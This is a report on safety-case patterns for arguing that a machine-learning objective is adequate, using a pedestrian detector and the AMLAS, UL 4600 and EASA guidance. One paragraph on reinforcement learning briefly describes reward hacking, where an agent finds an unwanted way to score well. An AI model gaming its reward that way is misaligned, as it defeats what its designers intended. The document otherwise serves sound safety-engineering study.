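# Assurance case patterns for arguing that a machine-learning objective is adequate

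## What it means to say that a learned system's objective is adequate

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes an image from a car's camera and returns a box around each person in it. A self-driving car approaching a road crossing uses those boxes to decide whether to stop. The program learns to tell a person from a lamp post from examples, rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers collect images, annotators draw boxes around the people in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its boxes match the annotators' boxes as closely as possible. The objective is the quantity that the algorithm minimizes. It consists of a formula for scoring errors, together with the images, labels and weights used to calculate it.

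Before such a car goes on the road, its makers may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For ordinary software, much of that argument relies on a written specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. The safety case therefore needs some reason to believe that a low value of the objective goes together with safe behaviour at the crossing. The adequacy claim is that optimising this objective on this data tends to produce the intended safe behaviour in the stated domain.

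The crossing example comes from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They imagined a self-driving car on UK roads in daylight, wrote requirements for its detector, trained a neural network on a public set of videos filmed from inside cars, and checked both the network and the videos against the requirements. In a similar example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system for country roads.

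### What training minimises, and what safety requires

The detector is trained by supervised learning. Engineers supply images with their correct labels and assume that some unknown function would give the right label for any image. Training searches for a function that approximates the unknown one, using a loss function to score the model's output on each example. If the label marks a person and the detector assigns probability $p$ to there being one, a common loss is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. The algorithm averages the loss over many examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the average, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that engineers ultimately want a function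 that also works on images outside the training set.

In symbols, training looks for

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h}\ \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(h)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $h$ is a candidate model, $h(x_i)$ is that model's output, $L$ is the loss function and $\hat h$ is the model that training returns. In the regularisation term, $\Omega(h)$ is a penalty on the model, usually on its complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Varshney (2016) explains in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that engineers add this term because, with few examples, a very flexible model can reach a low average loss on the training set and still have a high expected loss on new data.

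Safety requires a low value of something else:

$$H(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\mathrm{op}}}\big[\,C\big(x,\,h(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

$P_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the probability distribution of the scenes the car meets in real operation, within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. $x$ is now an image from one of those scenes and $y$ is what is really there. $C$ is the harm that follows when the detector outputs $h(x)$ in that scene. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over scenes, weighted by their probability, so $H(h)$ is the expected harm.

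This second formula adapts and simplifies the account in Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. They define safety as reducing both risk, meaning expected cost where the cost is severe enough to count as harm, and epistemic uncertainty, meaning harms whose probabilities nobody knows. Only the risk part appears in $H$, because taking an expectation requires knowing $P_{\mathrm{op}}$. $C$ also depends on the rest of the car, which the notation doesn't show. Failing to detect the same pedestrian may kill them in one design and cause no harm in another, where a separate sensor triggers the brakes.

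Almost every symbol changes between the two formulas. The loss $L$ compares an output with a label, so without extra weights it scores a missed pedestrian the same whether they are on the pavement or in the car's path, although the harm differs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, illustrate this with speed signs. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph and reading it as 70 mph are both misclassifications, but only the second is likely to kill someone. The training average is taken over $n$ collected images, while expected harm is taken over everything the car will meet. The label $y_i$ is an annotator's judgement of the true value $y$. The penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(h)$ has no counterpart in $H$.

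Varshney and Alemzadeh think it is nearly impossible to close the distance by putting $C$ directly into the training formula for machines that act in the physical world, because there are too many possible outcomes for anyone to list, let alone assign a value to. Engineers instead approach harm in stages. They write down a requirement, choose a measurable quantity to stand for it, collect data, and pick a loss that an algorithm can minimise.

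### The five links

An argument for adequacy has to hold at every stage of that chain, and so it breaks into five links.

1. Intent to written requirement. People want the car not to hit anyone. Gauerhof and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the detector, with the car 50 metres from the crossing, shall identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. "Close" means within one metre, and they assume that nobody steps into the road anywhere else. The 50 metres is their estimate of a comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road, with the car losing about 20 km/h every second. At that rate the braking alone takes only about 25 metres, so the rest is presumably reaction time or margin, though they do not say so. Safety engineers call the difference between what people intend a function to do and what the written requirements say the semantic gap.

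2. Requirement to metric. A safety metric is a measured quantity with a threshold. For SMIRK, the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres may not exceed 7%. Such a figure depends on settings that the requirement leaves open. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. One of them, ALFNet, missed 7.17% of the pedestrians when every box counted and 60.62% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did.

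3. Operation to data and labels. The $n$ examples stand in for $P_{\mathrm{op}}$, and the annotators' boxes stand in for the truth. In the videos that Gauerhof and colleagues used, most pedestrians were far nearer to the car than 50 metres. The videos contained no fog, nobody running and none of the signal-controlled "pelican" crossings common in the UK.

4. Metric to loss. A miss rate is a count of failures, and a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves a count exactly where it was, which gives the training algorithm no direction to move in. Engineers therefore minimise a smoother quantity, a surrogate loss, and somebody has to argue that lowering it also lowers the miss rate.

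5. Loss to the trained model's behaviour. Many different models can reach much the same average loss. They agree, roughly, on images like those in the data and may disagree elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the point almost as a matter of definition: the average loss is an estimate on data from one distribution, so minimising it leaves performance on a different distribution open.

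Each link can fail independently of the others. For example, SMIRK's posture requirement covers only upright pedestrians, so it excludes a person lying on the road. Neither a flawless loss function nor any later stage of the work would correct that omission.

Some learned components have no labels to match. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the current state of its environment at each step and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions to raise the expected sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A braking controller might earn a small reward for each metre of progress, lose a little for a harsh stop and lose a great deal for a collision. The designers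 choose those amounts, and the agent may find an unwanted way to score well, which is known as reward hacking. All five links still apply, with the reward function in place of the loss and a simulator or test track in place of the image set. A new complication is that the agent's own actions determine which situations it trains on. Hawkins and colleagues wrote their guidance mainly for supervised learning and suggest only that reinforcement learning "may also benefit" from it.

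### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that the objective is adequate means that the training process tends to produce a model that behaves as intended. Saying that the model meets its requirements means that one particular set of parameters satisfies written thresholds. The claim that the system is safe covers the whole car, including its brakes, its other sensors and the driver. Each of these claims can be true while another is false, but evidence for one is often some evidence for the others, which is probably why people confuse them.

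A poor objective can yield a model that passes its tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical markings in the images. Doctors had drawn these in ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was correlated with the label in the training images. An ordinary held-out test set (examples put aside before training) comes from the same source and contains the same ink, so relying on it improves the test score. In use, the network's output is supposed to inform the doctor's judgement, so the doctor would not yet have marked the lesion. The fault lay in the training data, which are as much a part of the objective as the loss function is, and a test set drawn from the same images has the same fault.

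A model can also fail when its objective is reasonable. D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records, changing only choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed that sets the initial parameters. Within each application, the resulting models did equally well on held-out data. On stress tests, which check behaviour that the held-out data does not cover, some did well and others badly. If the objective had simply conflicted with the intended behaviour, all the models for an application should have shown the same defect, but they did not. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that models can fail in this way even where the prediction problem is well aligned with what the application needs.

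An objective that cannot separate good copies from bad ones can still be adequate, depending on how often training produces a bad one, because the adequacy claim only says what tends to happen. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, the objective may still be adequate and the developers may simply have an unlucky model, which further testing might catch. If one run in three goes wrong, the objective leaves too much open, and the claim is false. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a bad copy could do before anyone noticed. A single training run cannot settle whether the objective is adequate.

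The car's safety depends on more than the detector's miss rate. A detector that misses more people than it should can still be part of a safe system if other components or a human driver compensate, so Hawkins and colleagues allow such redundancy to relax the requirements on the learned component. SMIRK's hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rates braking for a "ghost", an object that is not a pedestrian, as barely controllable. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would have a perfect miss rate but would make the car dangerous to the traffic behind it.

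### Why adequacy matters most where tests run out

If tests could cover every situation in the right proportions, engineers could measure the harm directly without considering how the model was produced, and the adequacy claim would be mostly academic. Some applications come close. Varshney notes that a web portal choosing its top news story can measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks, and no single mistake there hurts anyone.

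At a pedestrian crossing, a low overall miss rate can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, of whom 100 are running children. A detector that misses all 100 children and nobody else has a miss rate of 1%, well within a limit of 7%. If the test set contained no running children, the same detector would have a miss rate of zero. Adding more images does not reliably help, because the number of possible combinations of conditions is so large. For a system that reads road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations, not counting dirt on the lens. They also concede that collecting real footage of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car is not practicable.

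Real detectors do perform unevenly in this way, and an overall miss rate would not show it. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the top-performing methods it compared missed children more often than adults. It suggests that this may be because random street images contain few children, because children are small and move about more variably, or both. The later *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets, found a significantly higher miss rate for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, and put the average gap at 20.14%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were also biased against people seen from the side, which is how a person crossing in front of the car usually appears.

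Confidence about situations that the tests do not contain has to rest on other evidence, and the training objective is one of the few sources. If the engineers can show that the objective heavily penalised missing a running child, and that the training data contained enough running children in enough settings, they have some grounds for expecting the detector to find a running child in an untested situation.

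Whatever makes an event rare in the test set generally makes it rare in the training set too. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that where there are no training examples, the learned function depends entirely on inductive bias, meaning the preferences built into the type of model and the way it learns. The average loss then contains no term for the event, so minimising it is no evidence of how the model will handle that event. An adequacy argument based on ordinary data and an ordinary average is therefore weakest for rare events, where it is most needed. It becomes stronger only when somebody deliberately changes the objective. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios, demanding much lower error rates in those where mistakes do the most harm, and using data collection and cost-sensitive losses to reach them. Whether these measures succeed for a given scenario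 is an empirical question, but an assessor can examine them.

### Writing the argument down

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to some property, such as security or reliability. The best-known kind is the safety case. Each case starts with a top claim and works downwards until every branch ends in evidence. Engineers commonly draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has standard symbols for goals (claims), strategies (how a claim breaks down into smaller ones) and solutions (pieces of evidence). Context, assumptions and justifications attach to the side and give the terms on which a claim holds.

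A fragment for the detector, written as an indented list instead of a diagram, could look like this:

- Goal G1: The detector finds pedestrians at the crossing reliably enough for the car to stop.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each written safety requirement on the detector.
    - Goal G2: The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
      - Solution Sn1: The miss rate on test images that the developers never saw.

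Replacing "7%" with {maximum miss rate} and "50 metres" with {distance} turns the fragment into an argument pattern, a reusable structure with blanks to fill in for a particular system. Patterns save work, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) reports that most studies of them also stress better quality and more systematic construction across similar systems. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong place can be dangerous, and recommend explicit patterns partly to guard against this. For learned components, developers can take structures or prompts from the University of York's AMLAS, the autonomous-product safety standard UL 4600, and the learning-assurance guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

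One benefit of writing an argument this way is that a critic can point to the exact place where it might fail. A stated reason for doubt is called a defeater. One defeater for Sn1 is that the test images contain no running children. Another defeater, for the step from G2 up to G1, is that misses cluster on the same people, because a person who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. For a detector with a 7% miss rate, treating misses as independent gives a chance of less than two in a million of overlooking the same person in five consecutive frames, which is far too low.

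The objective does not appear in any of the four lines. They support the claim that the model meets a requirement, and they would be the same whether the detector had learned to recognise people or some incidental feature of the images. The adequacy claim would need its own goal beneath G1, for instance that minimising this loss on these training images tends to produce detectors that find pedestrians throughout the ODD. Sn1 could not support that goal alone, because it is one measurement of one trained model, on images that may well share the training set's gaps.

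## How AMLAS, UL 4600 and EASA organise the argument

A developer adding the missing goal about the objective would probably start from published guidance. AMLAS consists of argument patterns with blanks to fill in. UL 4600 is largely a set of topics that a safety case must address. EASA's guidance is a set of numbered objectives, many with suggested ways for an applicant to meet them. AMLAS covers a single learned component, UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle and whatever its safety relies on, and EASA's guidance covers safety-related machine learning anywhere in European civil aviation.

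### AMLAS: a pattern at the end of every stage

Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS in February 2021, and Paterson and colleagues described it again for a journal in 2025, with a road-sign detector as the worked example. The process runs alongside the development of one ML component, meaning a trained model together with the hardware and software it runs on. It has seventeen activities in six stages:

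1. Scoping. Engineers work out which system safety requirements fall on the component.
2. Requirements. They translate these into requirements on the model's outputs and check the translation.
3. Data management. They specify, collect and validate the data.
4. Model learning. They train a model and test it.
5. Verification. They check the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Deployment. They build the model into the system and test the result.

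The last activity of each AMLAS stage is to fill in a GSN pattern with the evidence from that stage, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. The scoping and requirements stages cover how intent is translated into a metric. Data management covers the data and labels, model learning covers the choice of loss and the training, and verification covers the trained model's behaviour.

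In indented form, the pattern for the scoping stage looks roughly like this:

- Goal G1.1: {ML component} satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it in {operating environment}.
  - Context: descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, and the list of allocated requirements.
  - Assumption A1.1: The allocated requirements are correct.
  - Strategy S1.1: Argue separately over development and deployment.
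    - Development: the argument that starts from the requirements on the model.
    - Deployment: the argument that the model still meets the requirements once it is part of the system.

Because of assumption A1.1, the argument leaves out much of the step from intent to requirement. The crossing requirement, for example, rests on an estimated stopping distance and an assumption about where people step into the road. If either were wrong, the car could hit someone even if every claim beneath G1.1 were true. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the overall system should contain a full argument for A1.1. That seems a sensible division of labour, since the people who train a detector may know little about the brakes. But it means that an AMLAS case can't show by itself that the objective matches what people intended, and at best shows that it matches a requirement set outside the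 case.

The scoping stage also makes engineers write down what the requirement depends on. The requirement does not yet mention an ML technique or a metric. It should have a criterion for acceptable risk, which Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking from the performance of an existing system, from existing standards, or from people who know the setting well. Engineers should also consider any human who oversees the component, including that person's possible automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

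One of their examples shows why the setting matters. Models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which differ between hospitals and change with demand and capacity. A low average loss on one hospital's records might therefore be weak evidence that the model will predict well at another hospital, or at the same hospital in a busier month, even if the loss function and the written requirement are unchanged.

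Developers may go through the stages several times. If verification shows that the model breaks a requirement under some conditions, they may have to collect more data, retrain, or reconsider the requirement. Paterson and colleagues give the example of changing the robustness requirements and then gathering more data to improve the model. Developers can discover a bad objective this way, but usually only through a failed test, because they have no particular reason to go back to the loss function if the model passes.

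AMLAS concentrates on off-line supervised learning, where developers finish training on labelled examples before the system goes into use. Paterson and colleagues mainly intend it for traditional models, such as convolutional neural networks that classify images, and not for large language models.

AMLAS has no legal force. It uses "shall" to mark required elements, but Hawkins and colleagues offer all of it as guidance only, and neither they nor the University of York accepts responsibility for losses from its use. Any influence it has comes from people choosing to adopt it. Paterson and colleagues report that it has been used in healthcare, automotive and aerospace, and that it has supported policy and industry guidance for defence, healthcare and the car industry.

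### UL 4600: topics that a safety case must cover

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit American standards body, first issued it in April 2020. The third edition (UL, 2023) is 291 pages long. The standard applies to the "item", UL's term for the vehicle plus anything else that materially affects its safety, such as road infrastructure, support services or route planning in the cloud.

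According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements" for developers to consider. Developers can skip prompts that are irrelevant to their vehicle. For the rest, they must argue that the risk is acceptable despite the problem described. UL calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told the magazine, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The standard is meant to help developers build a safety argument and to help others assess it.

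Developers can exclude a condition on the lists from the ODD, but then they have to argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a car whose ODD excludes snow may still meet unforecast snow, so the developers argue that it can stop safely in its lane. They also need evidence that snow is rare enough at that location for the occasional stop in a traffic lane to be an acceptable risk.

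The same reasoning would apply to fog, which was missing from the training videos that Gauerhof and colleagues used. The detector's developers could exclude fog, but they would then have to defend a claim about what the car does when fog comes down halfway through a journey. AMLAS's data requirements can also lead developers to make such a claim, but UL 4600 requires the argument to cover the whole vehicle, so the response to fog may not involve the detector.

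Some of the situations that UL places in scope would rarely appear in training data. One is a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground, traffic signals not working and injured people calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The developers might exclude such scenes from the ODD or rely on other parts of the vehicle, but a low training loss would not help them argue that the risk is acceptable.

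UL's scope statement covers the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including training data, test data and field reports. According to UL's summary, the standard also covers the validation of any learned function used in life-critical applications. Neither text mentions a loss function, a reward or the choice of objective. The general duty to argue that risk is acceptable would still cover a badly chosen loss if a developer or assessor recognised it as a source of risk. Prompt lists are meant to catch risks that people overlook, but they can only help with problems that somebody thought to list.

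UL 4600 also leaves the meaning of "safe" largely to the developer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that in the standard "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined by the safety case. These definitions are close to circular, and in practice the people who write the case have to say what they mean by safe and then show that they have achieved it. The standard contains no pass/fail criteria, so SMIRK's developers would have to set and defend the 7% limit on its miss rate themselves.

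UL 4600 also places ethical questions out of scope, including how severe one kind of accident is compared with another. This affects the objective because a loss function that penalises some mistakes more than others needs numbers for that comparison, such as how much worse it is to miss a child than to brake hard for an object that isn't there. Developers who follow UL 4600 have to find those numbers elsewhere.

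Credit for a human driver is also out of scope. A driverless car lacks SMIRK's fallback of a driver who can still brake, so its developers would need another safeguard or, presumably, a much lower miss rate. An objective that was adequate for SMIRK could therefore be inadequate for the driverless car, even with the same loss function.

Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, describes its assessment process in the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021). Conformance requires an independent assessor, who need not come from outside the company. This assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment is a self-assessment that uses expertise within the development team. The resulting report states how far the developer conforms to the standard but doesn't reveal the safety case's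 contents.

Under this arrangement, the people best placed to judge whether a loss function suits its purpose are likely to be colleagues of the people who chose it. An independent assessor who concentrates on completeness might notice that the case contains no argument about the loss, but would be less likely to notice a bad argument. Unless the developer publishes the safety case, nobody outside can check the reasoning.

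UL 4600 is a consensus standard issued under the auspices of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It binds a developer only where a regulator, a contract or another standard requires it, and UL intends standards for particular products to be able to require it. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking. Its list of changes doesn't mention machine learning. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes driverless trucks as the main addition in the third edition. In June 2026 ANSI's web store still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. Readers who don't want to buy the standard can consult UL's public voting draft (2019), most of which is identical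 to the first edition.

### EASA: numbered objectives along a W

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) covers Level 1 AI, which assists a human, and Level 2 AI, which works with a human as a team. EASA has left Level 3, its category for more autonomous systems, for a later document. The paper sets out what applicants should do in numbered objectives. Where practicable, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. It plans to complete these means as research projects, certification projects and industry standards progress.

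Learning assurance is the part of EASA's guidance that bears most directly on the training objective. It is the planned work by which an applicant shows that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Aviation engineers usually draw ordinary software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then back up through the tests for each level. EASA joins two Vs to form a W. The first runs down from the requirements through data management to training, then up to the verification of the trained model. The second runs down to the version of the model that will run on the target hardware, then up through checks on that version, on the data and on the requirements.

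The loss function belongs near the bottom of the left-hand V. The checks on the way up compare the trained model, rather than the loss itself, with the requirements, so they can reveal a bad choice of loss if it produces bad results on the test data. Objective LM-02 comes closer to comparing the loss with the requirements directly, because its anticipated means of compliance include describing how the chosen loss relates to the performance metrics.

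EASA adjusts the objectives according to the risk of the application. It has partly applied them to examples including a visual landing guidance system with the Swiss company Daedalean, automatic taxiing with Boeing, and the prediction of how fast aircraft climb and descend. These applications differ enough that a single rule for choosing a loss function would be hard to write. A landing system must locate a runway in camera images, while the climb predictor produces a number from flight data, and an error of the same size does different harm in each.

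EASA says that the Concept Paper isn't yet definitive guidance and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. But EASA may refer to the material in a particular project, for instance through a Certification Review Item, a document for settling how an applicant will deal with a certification issue. An applicant who ignores the paper therefore takes a risk, even though it is not law.

### From EASA's guidance to European rules

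In November 2025, EASA took the first step towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that the public had three months to comment. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, at Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

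The proposal does not bind applicants until EASA adopts the specifications and writes them into those regulations. What applicants will have to show about the objective depends largely on whether the final text includes the item on the loss function, and in what form. If EASA kept the item in binding rules, applicants would have to address the link between loss and metrics in writing, but if EASA moved it into supporting guidance, they might be able to show compliance in some other way.

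In a 2026 discussion paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance more generally, as evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably". An adequacy argument would fit that description, but so would good test results with no argument about the objective.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard in parallel. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and the engineering organisation SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication that August, but EUROCAE's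 *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

The date matters to EASA's applicants because EASA expects the committee's work to help fill in its means of compliance. Developers who use reinforcement learning will probably wait longer, because EUROCAE has scheduled a separate report on what ED-324 leaves out for them, targeted for June 2027. Until then, an aviation company that trains a controller on a reward will have to work out how much of the guidance applies.

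### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which is a type of ISO document that falls short of a full international standard. According to UL Solutions, which sells assessment and consulting services, it addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements. Its topics include deriving safety requirements for the AI system, handling data, analysing safety, monitoring after deployment and building an assurance argument. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies part of it to an object detector. ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps a good deal with AMLAS, but it applies only to road vehicles and sits alongside the other ISO standards that carmakers already follow. A carmaker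 could use it for the AI system and UL 4600 for the safety case of the whole vehicle.

### The five links compared

The guidance documents can support one another. Koopman notes that UL 4600 contains criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe what the case should look like, and AMLAS patterns could provide some of that structure. UL 4600 could supply part of the system-level argument that assumption A1.1 takes for granted. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers should use AMLAS with other standards. Combining the documents helps less with the step from metric to loss, because none of them contains a separate argument for it.

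For each link, a document may require a justification or only a record. If the makers of the crossing detector write that they minimised the average of $-\ln p$ and judge the result by its miss rate, they have provided a record. An assessor can check that it is accurate, but has no reasoning to dispute. To justify the choice, the makers would claim that lowering this average also lowers the miss rate within 50 metres, and support the claim with, for example, measurements from several training runs. An assessor could then object that the runs were too few or too similar, or that most of the pedestrians in the images were nearer than 50 metres.

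EASA's item on the loss function falls between the two. It is useful because it makes applicants think about the link between loss and metrics, but their description could be accurate even if the link were weak, so the table counts the item as a record. AMLAS requires an argument about model learning as a whole, and a developer could defend the loss function there. However, none of the seventeen activities is specifically about the loss, so a less careful developer could concentrate on the type of network and its test results.

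| Link | AMLAS | UL 4600 (scope statement and UL's summary) | EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to written requirement | Justification for the requirements on the model; A1.1 assumes that the system requirements above them are correct | Justification, including the developer's own account of what "safe" means | Justification, through a safety assessment |
| Requirement to metric | Justification, in the requirements argument | Justification that the risk is acceptable; the developer sets the thresholds | Justification, as part of the safety assessment |
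| Operation to data and labels | Justification, in the data argument | Justification that the risk is acceptable despite incomplete or biased training data | Justification that the data are correct, complete and representative |
| Metric to loss | Justification for model learning as a whole; no activity devoted to the loss | Not mentioned | Record of how the loss relates to the performance metrics (LM-02) |
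| Loss to trained behaviour | Justification, in the learning and verification arguments | Justification, through validation of learned functions | Justification that the model is robust and free of unintended behaviour |

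## Turning a safety requirement into something measurable

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use the pedestrian crossing example to show how the first two stages turn the 50-metre requirement into figures that a test engineer could check.

### From 50 metres to 0.93

The first translation requires every bounding box that the detector produces to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This is measurable, but it limits only the size of the boxes. A detector would comply if it produced no boxes, if its boxes covered only people's heads, or if they were the right size but two metres to the left. The translation also omits the 50 metres and the crossing, though perhaps the original requirement is still meant to supply them. Hawkins and colleagues say that the 10% limit draws on knowledge of the system architecture, but they don't explain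 what about the architecture makes 10% tolerable and 15% not.

They then refine this into two performance requirements:

- The component shall determine the position of a specified feature in each frame to within 5 pixels.
- It shall identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

These fix some of the problems, but "accuracy" normally means the share of answers that are right. If 93 of every 100 test images show an empty crossing, a program that always answers "nobody" has an accuracy of 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues probably mean the share of people found, which would make the figure equivalent to SMIRK's 7% limit on misses, but the requirement doesn't specify this, so whoever runs the test can choose either measure.

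The 5-pixel limit is harder to interpret, because the harm from an error in the image depends on the geometry of the road. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. For a person 50 metres away, a sideways error of 5 pixels is 25 centimetres, which hardly matters. But the person's feet appear only 30 pixels below the horizon, so if the car judges distance by where they meet the road, placing them 5 pixels too high turns 50 metres into 60. At 10 metres, the same error adds only about 35 centimetres. The limit is therefore much looser at 50 metres, the distance in the original requirement. It may still be fine if another sensor measures distance, but then somebody has to write that assumption down.

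Two robustness requirements complete the example: the component shall perform as required across the defined range of lighting, and it shall identify a person whatever their pose. The second is very demanding if taken literally, and no test can show that the component meets it, because nobody can list every pose.

For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, and require the same performance over all of them. These levels form 1,728 combinations. Varying one feature at a time would require far fewer tests, but it would miss combinations such as a damaged sign in heavy rain at night.

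### Whether 0.93 is the right number

AMLAS gives no reason for the 0.93 threshold. Hawkins and colleagues take the example from earlier work to show what a performance requirement looks like, so treating the figure as a recommendation would be unfair. Still, a developer who copied the form of the example would have a threshold without an argument for it.

Paterson and colleagues describe how such an argument could go. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's rule for deciding that a sign is present then determine how often the detector must be right in a single frame. Paterson and colleagues do not show the arithmetic, but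 for their imaginary car they arrive at correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, and estimated positions within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position.

Whether 0.93 is good enough at the crossing depends on how misses cluster, what rule triggers the brakes, how many people the car meets and what other sensors it has. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the car brakes if the detector finds a person in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the detector finds people in 93% of frames and its misses are independent, the car fails to brake for about one person in 325 during that half-second. If the misses cluster completely, so that the detector finds 93% of people in every frame and the others in none, it still satisfies the requirement, but the car fails to brake for about one person in 14.

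Engineers lose more information when they combine several requirements into one score. Paterson and colleagues replace their three stop-sign requirements with a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of reported objects that are real, against recall, the share of real objects found, as the confidence threshold varies. mAP is the mean of this area over object types, so with only one type here, it equals the average precision. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the new requirement but misses twice as many stop signs as the original one allowed.

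Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the three requirements. For position, a reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the annotated box enough. They propose to use the development images to show that a box with too little overlap is also more than 1.2 metres out. This would show that the overlap test is not too strict, but the safety argument needs the converse, that a box more than 1.2 metres out always fails the test.

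### The Stage 2 argument

Developers record the translation in the AMLAS pattern for Stage 2, which in indented form looks roughly like this:

- Goal G2.1: The model satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to the component.
  - Strategy S2.1: Argue over the {ML safety requirements}.
  - Justification J2.1: {how and why the engineers developed these requirements from the allocated ones}.
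    - Goal G2.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements.
      - Strategy S2.2: Argue over each type of requirement.
        - Goal G2.4: The model satisfies the performance requirements.
        - Goal G2.5: The model satisfies the robustness requirements.
    - Goal G2.3: The ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements.
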